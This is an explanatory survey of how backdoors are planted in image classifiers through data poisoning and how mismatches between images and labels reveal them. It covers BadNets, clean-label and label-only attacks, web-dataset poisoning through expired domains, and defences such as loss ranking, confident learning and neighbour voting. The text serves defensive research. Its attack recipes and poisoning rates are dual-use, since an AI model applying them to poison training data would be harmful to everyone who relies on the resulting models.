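# Detecting neural Trojans by checking whether inputs match their labels

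## How a Trojan is planted and why it can leave wrong labels behind

A neural Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a trained neural network shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a few bright pixels, a faint pattern spread over a whole picture, or a real object such as a pair of glasses. The network works as its owner expects unless a trigger is present, in which case it outputs the target label, an answer that an attacker chose beforehand. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face recognition system that identifies any face as Bill Gates if a specific symbol is present.

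An attacker makes an adversarial example by computing a small change to one particular image, without altering the model. To plant a backdoor, an attacker instead alters the model, usually through its training data, so that it associates a trigger with a chosen label. The trigger then works on almost any image. The simplest way to plant a backdoor leaves wrong labels on some training images. A content-label check is any test that looks for such mismatches by comparing what an input shows with the label attached to it or predicted for it.

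### Classifiers and label loss

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The classifier learns from a training set of pictures, each with one label. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, has ten labels, including "bird", "truck" and "deer", and 5,000 training images for each.

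Training means adjusting the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers fit the labels. A loss function measures the misfit on each example, and the training procedure looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the whole set as small as possible. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stated label:

label loss = −log p(stated label | image)

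If the model gives the stated label a probability of 0.9, the label loss is about 0.105 (with natural logarithms). If that probability is only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, about 44 times as much. Examples with a high loss also influence the model more during training. The gradient of this loss with respect to the stated label's score is proportional in size to one minus the label's probability, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

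A defender can use the same number. A classifier trained on correctly labelled data will give "bird" a very low probability when shown a truck, so a truck labelled "bird" will have a high label loss, which marks it as suspect. This works only if the classifier has not already learned the wrong label, because training long enough on a mislabelled truck can lower the loss on that truck too. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) object to many existing defences because these defences search inside a model that has already fitted the labels in question. A content-label check therefore needs a judge, a person or model whose reading of the image does not depend on the label being checked.

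### The standard attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that most later work starts from. The attacker chooses a target label and a trigger, then picks training images at random from other classes and adds the trigger to copies of them. The attacker gives these copies the target label and adds them to the training set. The network is then trained on the original images and the altered copies together.

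Suppose the target label is "bird" and the trigger is a small pattern in the corner of the image. One poisoned example shows a truck with the pattern and the label "bird". Thousands of correctly labelled trucks in the training set teach the model that trucks are not birds, and only the pattern distinguishes this truck from them. If other poisoned images show ships and dogs, the pattern is also all they have in common, so the model can lower its loss by associating it with "bird" whatever else the picture contains. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the trigger in such attacks as a strong shortcut that the explicit mislabelling encourages the model to learn.

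So the wrong label does real work in the attack. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the standard attack mostly failed, because the model could recognise those images without the trigger. (Later attackers got round this by making the images harder to recognise.)

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as one of the triggers. They tested all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the attack, and at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger failed to receive the attacker's label. They then moved to US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Across three sticker designs, the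 network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tests such a network will normally measure its accuracy on images held back from training. Those images contain no trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor. The clean traffic-sign network averaged 90.0% on ordinary signs, and the three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. A careful buyer might have questioned one of them, because its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 76.3%. But a drop like that could just as easily mean the network was poorly trained, and the accuracy of the digit networks hardly fell. Testing directly for the backdoor would require images containing the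 trigger, which only the attacker knows.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the model and so has little reason to limit the number of poisoned images. Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 to find out how few were needed, and about 75 poisoned images among 50,000 made it very effective. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed an even smaller proportion in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, where around 50 poisoned images in a set of some 600,000 face images gave a success rate above 90%. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

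With so few wrong labels, casual inspection is unreliable even when the errors are blatant. Someone who looks through 500 random CIFAR-10 images has a 47% chance of seeing none of the 75 mislabeled ones. A useful check has to cover the whole set, or at least select the images a person should look at.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In symbols, with f for the model, T for the operation that adds the trigger and t for the target label:

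attack success rate = P[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition y ≠ t excludes images that truly belong to the target class, since the model should give those the target label anyway. Studies normally report the attack success rate alongside clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model gets right. Some studies count only triggered images from one source class, and the result then depends heavily on which classes are chosen. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely correct labels, and it still labeled 6.1% of triggered dogs "cat", but only 0.1% of triggered trucks "deer", so a 6% success rate from dog to cat is not evidence of a backdoor.

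The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, measured over either the whole training set or a single class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) define both rates in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. If an attacker poisons 75 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class, the rate is 1.5% for that class but 0.15% for the whole set.

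A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags by mistake. Because poisoned examples are so rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag far more clean examples than poisoned ones. For example, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, run on the 50,000 images of which 75 are poisoned, flags 60 poisoned images and about 499 clean ones. Fewer than one in nine flagged images is poisoned, and the 15 poisoned images it misses stay in the set.

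### What the attacker alters

A training example has two parts, the image and the label, and an attacker may change both or only one.

| Kind of attack | Image | Label | Does the label fit the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Carries the trigger | Changed to the target label | No |
| Clean-label | Carries the trigger, often with other slight changes | Correct | Yes |
| Label-only | Untouched | Changed | No |

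The BadNets attack is dirty-label. Clean-label attacks put the trigger on images that a person would agree belong to the target class. In label-only attacks, the most recent of the three, the trigger never appears in the training set. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 models by changing 1,000 labels and nothing else.

Authors define clean-label attacks differently. Turner and colleagues require every poisoned example to look correctly labelled to a human. Guo and colleagues call an attack clean-label when the attacker cannot influence the labelling, as does the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The table follows Turner and colleagues' definition because a content-label check depends on whether the label appears to match the input.

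The table also shows which attacks a check on the training set can catch. Hiding the trigger does not help a dirty-label attacker much, because users can still notice that the image and label do not match, as Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022) point out in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*. They describe the clean-label attack as a way to evade detectors that look for such mismatches. In a label-only attack, by contrast, the wrong labels are the only evidence in the data, so a search for strange pixels finds nothing.

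### Two places to compare image and label

A defender can check before training whether each image matches the label it was given. At that stage, the defender has time to rank all the examples by suspicion and delete the worst ones. Dirty-label and label-only attacks leave mismatches that this check can find.

A wrong label can also appear in the trained model's predictions. When a backdoored network reads a triggered stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the prediction doesn't match the picture. This mismatch occurs however the backdoor was planted, even by a clean-label attack that leaves no wrong labels in the training set, because the attacker's purpose is to make the model give a wrong answer. But it appears only when someone presents the trigger, so the defender has to check each input and tell attacks from the model's ordinary mistakes, sometimes quickly. Guo and colleagues mention autonomous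 driving as a case where a slow detector would be of little use.

### Who can tamper with the data, and what the defender holds

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The company can alter the data, the labels and the training procedure. The customer receives only the finished model, so they can't check the training labels and have to work with the model's predictions. Checking the training set makes sense when the attacker instead gets bad data to someone who trains the model honestly.

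An attacker can plant a Trojan through data scraped from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied collections such as LAION-400M, which lists the web addresses and captions of images that users download themselves. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys one can choose which image later users get. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection for $60. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset at the time, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined have since added integrity checks to detect swapped files.

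Someone who buys an expired domain can change the picture hosted there but not its caption. Because the caption was written before the swap, a picture of a dog can end up under a caption about a truck. An attacker who doesn't control the labels is limited to clean labels only if someone labels the images after the tampering.

Outsourced annotation can let an attacker control the labels but not the images. The creators of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images, had workers label them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Jha and colleagues argue that workers' labels are noisy enough for a colluding group to slip in malicious ones unnoticed. This noise also makes poisoned labels harder for defenders to detect, because an honest mistake can look exactly like one. Chen and colleagues describe an insider on a company's data collection team, who can supply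 both images and labels. In every case the attacker also needs a way to present the trigger to the finished model. NIST regards this requirement as unique to backdoors among attacks on training data.

Researchers make very different assumptions about what the defender has, and a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing them. Dey and Islam assume the defender has only the images and their labels, with no examples known to be correct and no hint that an attack took place, though the defender may run a public image model on the images. *Neural Cleanse* assumes the defender has the trained model and a set of correctly labelled samples. Trusted samples make the problem considerably easier, because the defender can use them to train a model that checks the suspect labels without having been trained on them.

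## Checking labels with a trusted classifier and human reviewers

To check the labels, a defender who has some trusted images can train an ordinary classifier on those images alone, run it on every example in the suspect training set, and record each example's label loss. Sorting the examples by loss, highest first, puts the least plausible labels at the top. A person then reviews the top of the list and decides which labels are wrong.

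The classifier must not be trained on the suspect data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that networks learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones, so a model trained on the suspect data may soon have a lower loss on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. Some filters therefore treat examples with a low loss early in training as poisoned, but this fails when the data contain wrong labels and no trigger. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested such a filter on CIFAR-10 images with flipped labels. Only 69.0% of the images it selected as clean were clean, compared with the 83.3% expected from random selection.

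### The filtering experiment

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an early version of their work on label-consistent attacks, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tried this check on the standard BadNets attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean CIFAR-10 images, which represented thoroughly inspected images or images from a trusted source, and ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The classifier gave the stated label a probability close to zero for most of the poisoned images. Among the 300 images with the lowest label probabilities, the researchers found more than 20 poisoned ones, which were clearly mislabelled. The later version describes the same test in terms of label loss, which ranks the images in the same order.

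The poisoned images make up 0.2% of the dataset, so 300 images drawn at random would contain 0.6 of them on average. About 20 (6.7%) of the first 300 images in the sorted list are poisoned, some 33 times the base rate. The poisoned ones are pictures of trucks, dogs and ships that all have the same wrong label and the same black-and-white pattern in one corner. A reviewer who looks at the first 300 images, 0.6% of the dataset, would see similarities that are hard to attribute to careless labelling.

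Removing the attack is much harder. About 80 poisoned images are further down the list, and Turner and colleagues found that about 75 were enough for a very effective backdoor. A defender who deletes the 20 and trains on the rest will probably still get a backdoored model. Deleting all 300 without looking at them would leave the same 80 and also remove 280 clean images.

The classifier is part of the problem. If most of the poisoned images had probabilities near zero and only about 20 were among the first 300, then about 280 clean images must have had probabilities at least as low as those of the poisoned images outside the first 300. A classifier that has seen only about 100 images per class will make many confident mistakes, and each mistake puts a clean image on the list. A better classifier would rank those images lower. But it would still miss some poisoned images, because Turner and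 colleagues chose the images to poison at random, without excluding the target class. With ten classes of equal size, about ten of the 100 poisoned images would already belong to the target class and so be correctly labeled.

So the check works better for detecting that data has been poisoned than for cleaning it. Detection is still quite useful, because a defender who has seen the corner pattern can search the other 49,700 images for it or discard everything from the same supplier. Searching for the pattern requires a trigger that people can see.

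### Counting the labels

A cruder test, which needs no classifier, is to count the images in each class. Every poisoned example in a standard attack has the target label, so the target class should contain more images than expected. Chen and colleagues considered this test for their face recognition data but rejected it because, even in the clean data, some people had far more pictures than others and most labels had different counts.

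The extra images could easily go unnoticed in their dataset, which had 1,283 people and around 600,000 images, or about 468 per person on average. The researchers had kept only people with at least 100 images. With the more effective triggers, their attacks needed between 57 and 115 poisoned images to work well. If an attacker chose a target with only 100 genuine images and added 115 poisoned ones, the class would more than double in size but still have less than half the average number of images.

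Counting the images in each class would work better on CIFAR-10, where every class has exactly 5,000 training images and a class of 5,100 would stand out. But the creators of research datasets arrange that balance, and a defender who gathers images from outside sources usually has no expected count to compare with. Counting also can't detect an attacker who only modifies images already in the target class, because the count stays the same.

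Chen and colleagues also tried a test that ignores the labels. They averaged all the training images and removed the 5% furthest from that average. This removed none of the poisoned images in the two attacks they tested. A photograph of a face with glasses and the name attached to it are each ordinary for the dataset, and neither test checks whether they belong together.

### Ordinary labelling errors

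Even a perfect judge of labels would raise false alarms, because datasets contain many wrong labels that no attacker put there. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for them in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm first flagged suspicious labels, and five workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged example they checked. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. The image sets differed widely:

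| Test set | Images | Flagged by the algorithm | Confirmed wrong by people | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These rates are lower bounds, since nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, which is about twice the lower bound. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The training set has similar problems. *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, an MIT lecture page, reports more than 100,000 label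 issues in ImageNet.

If the CIFAR-10 training set has the same error rate as its test set, about 270 of its 50,000 labels are wrong before any attack. If an attack then poisoned 100 images, a classifier or reviewer that flagged every wrong label and nothing else would flag about 370 images, about 27% of them poisoned. At ImageNet's error rate of 12%, a set of the same size would contain 6,000 natural errors, and less than 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

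In Turner and colleagues' experiment, most of the clean images near the top of the list were probably there because the classifier was weak. With strong classifiers, natural labelling errors become the main reason. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied the same kind of ranking to data with no attack, ordering ImageNet's validation images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the stated label. Among the 3.8% of images with the lowest averages, 58% had wrong labels, against 11.1% overall. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. Another 26% were correctly labelled but showed several objects, so the classifiers may have named a different one. Better classifiers therefore identify wrong labels more accurately, but they can't distinguish an attacker's wrong labels from an annotator's mistakes.

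### Confident learning and the shape of an attack

Northcutt and colleagues flagged labels with an algorithm called confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, designed it for datasets with no trusted part. It starts from predictions for images that the model did not train on. To get these for a whole dataset, the user runs cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts, training on all but one, predicting the labels of the part left out, and repeating until every image has a prediction.

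The next step sets a threshold for each class, equal to the model's average confidence on images that have that label:

threshold for class j = average of p(j | image) over all images labelled j

An image labelled i counts as a probable member of class j if the model's probability for j reaches that class's threshold, which is the model's average probability for j on images labelled j. If several classes qualify, only the most probable one counts. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for "truck" and 0.6 for "cat". An image labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.65 for "cat" counts as a probable cat, but an image labelled "ship" with a probability of 0.7 for "truck" does not count as a probable truck. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

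These counts go into a table with the stated labels as rows and the probable true classes as columns. Entries on the diagonal are images whose labels look right, and every other entry counts probable errors of one particular kind, such as cats labelled "dog". After scaling the rows to match the actual number of images with each label, the user can read off an estimate of how many labels are wrong. In their 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues flagged that number of images, starting with those that had the lowest margin:

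margin = p(stated label | image) − highest p(any other label | image)

People confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as wrong, but only about 20% for CIFAR-10. The other flagged images were often labelled correctly but unusual, such as a picture taken from inside a cockpit and labelled "airplane".

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class of the image. Northcutt and colleagues give the example that a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". Under the assumption, every leopard has the same chance of each wrong label. A backdoor attack breaks this assumption because the attacker gives wrong labels only to images with the trigger, not to other images of the same classes. The attacker's wrong labels also all fall in one target class and come from classes that may look nothing like it, which is unusual but consistent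 with the assumption. In the table, 100 poisoned images drawn evenly from nine other classes would add about 11 to each off-diagonal entry in the "bird" row. Natural errors tend to collect in a few entries for similar classes, such as cats and dogs. A defender could use this difference to separate an attack from ordinary noise, although it would be much less visible if the attacker poisoned images from only one similar-looking class.

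Confident learning has a more serious problem when the data is poisoned. Cross-validation stops a model from memorising the wrong label of the image being checked, but it doesn't stop the model from learning a trigger that other images share. If 100 poisoned images are split across five parts, each training run includes about 80 of them, at the same 0.2% rate as in the full set. That is probably enough to plant the backdoor. If so, the trigger will make the model predict "bird" with high confidence on the 20 poisoned images it didn't train on, and their labels will look correct.

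The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends confident learning for choosing suspicious examples for human review in dirty-label attacks. This is sound advice if the predictions come from a model trained on trusted data, but otherwise the method may miss the very attacks that succeed. This fits a remark in *VDC* (2023), which uses a multimodal model as the judge, that existing detectors for noisy labels and for poisoned samples each perform well only in their own domain.

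### What human reviewers catch

A reviewer checking Turner and colleagues' list may not recognise all 20 of its poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues measured how well people detect poisoned images, using 48 professionals from three data labelling companies. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and had a different group of three people inspect each dataset. The reviewers saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

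Across ten attacks that changed both image and label, the human reviewers missed 10.8% of the poisoned examples on average. They missed 8.3% for an attack that only flipped labels and planted no backdoor. For five attacks that altered images and kept the labels correct, including clean-label backdoors, they missed over 86%. They flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so they were only slightly more likely to flag a correctly labelled poisoned image than a clean one. They evidently detected the dirty-label attacks by checking whether the labels matched the images.

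Given these error rates, the classifier should go first. If reviewers with the same rates checked all 50,000 images in Turner and colleagues' experiment, they would find about 89 of the 100 poisoned images and also flag about 4,560 clean ones. On the sorted list of 300, they would find about 18 of the 20 poisoned images and flag at least 26 clean ones, probably more because the list contains many difficult pictures. Checking every image catches far more of the poison, but it takes 167 times as many inspections and leaves thousands of false alarms to sort out. Reviewers may also make more errors on a real dataset. About one in ten of the images Zeng and colleagues' reviewers saw was poisoned, and people may pay less attention when only one in 500 is.

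The wording of the question can also affect a reviewer's answer. The people who validated ImageNet's labels were asked whether a particular label applied to an image, which encourages them to say yes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) repeated the task with other labels as well, and for nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes the same bias in checks of labelled objects. To reduce it, the paper mixed objects of all classes and had annotators choose each object's class without a suggested answer, which took about twice as long. The bias could matter a great deal if the attacker relabels images from a similar class, though it hardly matters for a truck labelled "bird". In one of Volkov and colleagues' corrections, ImageNet had labelled a sidewinder as a Saharan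 horned viper, a snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. The annotators confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Other studies have tested whether people can spot the trigger without help from the label. In *WaNet* (2021), 40 people judged whether pictures of traffic signs were genuine. They misjudged at most 7.7% of the pictures when the triggers came from earlier attacks. With WaNet's own trigger, a slight warping of the whole image, they misjudged 38.6% of the poisoned pictures, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

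In later tests, people detected clean-label attacks at rates closer to chance. The volunteers in *Megatron* (2024) saw a clean image and its poisoned version side by side and had to pick the poisoned one. For about half of the poisoned images, fewer than 48% of the answers were right. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people, briefed on what triggers usually look like, tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They failed nearly 80% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. The researchers who ran these three tests had also designed the attacks and wanted them to look inconspicuous. But Zeng and colleagues, who were building a defence, got much the same result for images with correct labels.

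### Where the trusted images come from

Turner and colleagues suggest that a defender without a trusted source could get clean images by thoroughly inspecting part of the training set. A random sample of 1,024 images from their poisoned set would contain about two poisoned images, and at the human miss rate of 10.8%, reviewers would most likely remove both. If a tenth of the data were poisoned, the sample would contain about 102 poisoned images, and reviewers would miss about 11.

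A few missed poisoned images can badly weaken defences that rely on a clean reference set. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that examines the frequency patterns in images and uses 100 clean CIFAR-10 images as its reference. It caught 99.95% of BadNets images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 reference images was poisoned. When they used *Neural Cleanse* to remove a backdoor from a traffic-sign model, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 18.8% with a clean reference set, but only to 62.7% when 30 of the 1,000 reference images were poisoned. They did not test Turner and colleagues' classifier this way. It may be less sensitive to missed images, since a couple of wrong labels among 1,024 shouldn't change an ordinary classifier much.

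Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset of the dataset without using any trusted images. A model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned data, so the method searches for a split where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. It takes the training part to be clean, which requires clean examples to outnumber poisoned ones. Trying every split is impossible, so a small auxiliary network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 according to its loss, and the method adjusts these weights during training. It repeats the process with different random seeds, combines the weights from all the runs, and keeps the examples with the highest combined weights.

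In tests on four datasets, Meta-Sift selected subsets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks. Selecting a clean subset is easier than finding every poisoned image, because the defender can reject all doubtful images and still have enough left. Zeng and colleagues note that less than 1% of a dataset can be enough for an effective defence. Some newer defences need even less. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) checks label consistency with ten trusted images per class. For CIFAR-10, that is 100 images, few enough for several people to examine each one independently.

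## Comparing a label with similar images and with features learned without labels

A defender who has no trusted images can compare the training examples with one another. If a picture labelled "bird" closely resembles hundreds of pictures labelled "truck", its label is probably wrong. Pixels are a poor measure of resemblance, since two photographs of the same truck against different backgrounds can differ in almost every pixel. Most methods therefore compare feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each image just before its final layer turns them into label scores. ResNet-18, a common network in these experiments, computes 512 such numbers per image. A network that has learned to recognise objects gives similar images similar vectors, so images with nearby vectors should usually have the same label.

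### Voting among nearest neighbours

The simplest check compares an example's label with the most common label among the k training examples whose vectors are closest to the example's vector, where k is a chosen number. It flags the example if the two labels differ.

Suppose k is 5 and the example is a truck with a trigger, labelled "bird". Of its five nearest neighbours, three are labelled "truck", one "ship" and one "bird". "Truck" wins, so the check flags the example. But if three of the five neighbours were other poisoned trucks, "bird" would win and the example would pass. A larger k makes this less likely, because the attacker needs more poisoned images in the same neighbourhood. If k is too large, though, the neighbourhood includes other classes and the check starts flagging correct labels.

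In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu used the vote to correct labels instead of deleting examples. Their method gives an example its neighbours' most common label if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1. For the truck above, the share is 0.6, so it gets its proper label at a threshold of 0.5 but stays a "bird" at 0.7. They expected attackers to flip the labels of examples far from the boundary between two classes, where a wrong label does the most damage. A wrong label is easy to find there because nearly all the neighbours agree.

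The researchers tested this on breast cancer records, spam and handwritten digits, each as a two-class problem with 100 training examples. The attack flipped the labels that would most increase a simple classifier's error. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Relabelling brought it back to about the clean level for the medical records and spam, and almost to that level for the digits. Without an attack, relabelling slightly increased the error, probably because it changed some correct labels. The method also relied on some trusted data, because the researchers used a separate clean set to choose k. The attack had no trigger and only tried to make the classifier worse in general.

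### Correct labels in the wrong neighbourhood

Deep k-NN applies the same vote to a deep network's feature vectors. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed it for targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image and uses no trigger. Say the attacker wants the model to call a certain airplane a frog. The attacker takes pictures of frogs, correctly labelled, and changes them so slightly that people still see frogs, while the network gives them nearly the same vectors as the airplane. An attack called feature collision does this by finding the image x that minimises

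‖φ(x) − φ(airplane)‖² + β ‖x − frog‖²

where φ(x) is the feature vector of x. The first term pulls the vector towards the airplane's, the second keeps the pixels close to the original frog's, and β sets the balance between them. A network trained on these images learns to answer "frog" in that part of feature space, and the airplane lies there too.

The same change makes the poisoned images detectable. A frog labelled "frog" looks correct to a person, but the image's vector lies among those of airplanes, so most of its nearest neighbours are labelled "airplane". With two poisoned frogs and k set to 3, each poisoned frog can have at most one other poisoned frog among its neighbours, so at least two of the three are airplanes. More generally, poisoned images can't form a majority of the neighbours if k is more than twice their number.

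Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision images. It removed 799 of the 800, along with 0.6% of the clean images. Against a stronger attack that surrounds the target with five poisoned images, it removed all 510 poisoned images across 102 sets, along with 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks worked afterwards. The researchers recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in a class. If the classes differ in size, they first duplicate images in the smaller ones, because a small class can be outvoted even among the nearest neighbours of its own images. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced another targeted attack, reports that most poisoned images pass the check when they outnumber the training images from the target's true class.

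Later results are much weaker. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images from each of three targeted attacks. On average it found 19 to 219 of the 500, depending on the attack and on how much the attacker could change each image. It probably missed many of them because they stayed within their own class in feature space. With k set to 5,000, the poisoned images were too few to win the vote by themselves. Deep k-NN did worst against gradient matching, finding 19 to 56 images. That attack changes images so that training on them pushes the network's parameters in the direction the attacker wants, and it doesn't try to move an image's vector next to the target's.

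Gradient matching nevertheless succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials after the filtering, down from 75% to 100%. The filter probably did not cause this drop. The filtered models were also about five percentage points less accurate than the undefended ones, and removing some 200 of 50,000 images is far too small a change to explain that. The training runs probably differed in some other way.

Guo and colleagues describe Deep k-NN as a defence against clean-label backdoors, but Peri and colleagues excluded backdoors from their tests because they require the attacker to alter the input at test time. Whether the check would work depends on how the attacker made the images. An image of a bird with a small pattern in the corner may well have features close to those of other bird images, in which case its neighbours will share its label and it will pass the check.

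### Which network supplies the features

In both of Peri and colleagues' tests, the network had learned its features from clean images. A defender with only suspect data might instead use features from a network trained on that data. Dey and Islam measured how much this difference matters. They used FLIP, Jha and colleagues' label-only attack, to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels so that a model trained on them would classify images of dogs containing the trigger as cats. They then scored every image by the share of its nearest neighbours that had a different label, and repeated the scoring with features from different networks.

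The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw these labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is only a control, since anyone with the correct labels wouldn't need the check. It shows that wrong labels, rather than training on labels in general, make the features poor for this purpose. To fit the wrong labels, the network moves the vectors of mislabelled dogs towards those of cats, so the dogs' new neighbours agree with the wrong label.

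The neighbour vote was not an adequate defence even with good features. Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images according to the DINOv2 vote and retrained the model, but it still classified 53.6% of triggered dogs as cats, compared with about 95% before. Comparing each image with the average vector of each class, instead of with its neighbours, reduced this to about 25%. The attack was hard to stop partly because some dogs look like cats. In the clean data, at least half the neighbours of 265 dogs were labelled "cat", so an attacker could relabel any of these dogs "cat" without the neighbours outvoting the new label. No truck had that many deer among its neighbours. When the attack was meant to make the model classify trucks as deer, the comparison with class averages lowered its success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%.

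### Retraining without a suspicious group

Activation clustering deliberately uses the features of the poisoned network. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued that a backdoored network classifies images as "speed limit" for two different reasons. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in a genuine example, but those of a stop sign together with the trigger in a poisoned one. The two kinds of image should therefore have different feature vectors even though they share a label.

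The method trains a network on the suspect data, collects the feature vectors for each label, reduces them to ten numbers each, and divides them into two clusters. This always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. For that, the researchers proposed a test they call exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes the suspicious cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed images:

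score = (number classified as their stated label) ÷ (number classified as the most common other class)

A score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. If the new network classifies 90 of 100 removed "speed limit" images as stop signs and 5 as speed limits, the score is 5/90, or about 0.06. The method uses the new network to check whether the content of a whole group of examples matches their label.

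In ten poisoned classes from handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the highest score for a poisoned cluster was 0.13 and the lowest for a clean one was 3.54. The test therefore also works on text. In the film reviews, the attacker had added a signature to positive reviews and labelled them "negative", and the new network classified 95% of the removed reviews as positive. The test usually reveals the true class as well, so the defender can relabel the images and continue training. On the digits, this removed the backdoor after 14 passes through the relabelled images, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

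Poisoned images made up a large share of the target class in these attacks, between 10% and 33%, whereas 1.5% was enough for Turner and colleagues. The test also depends on clustering that separates poisoned images from clean ones, and Guo and colleagues note that they don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. Better features don't help, because the clusters exist only in a network that has learned the trigger. In the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering's AUROC within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122 when Dey and Islam replaced the poisoned network's features with DINOv2's.

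A clean-label attack should defeat the relabelling test even if the clustering is perfect. The removed cluster would consist of bird images labelled "bird", and the new network would classify most of them as birds, giving the cluster a high score that wrongly indicates it is clean. A defender can instead treat the smaller cluster as poisoned without looking at its content. Han and colleagues tried this on four clean-label backdoors. It lowered the success rate of one attack from 91% to 4% but also reduced accuracy by five percentage points, and it had almost no effect on the other three attacks.

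### Training the features without labels

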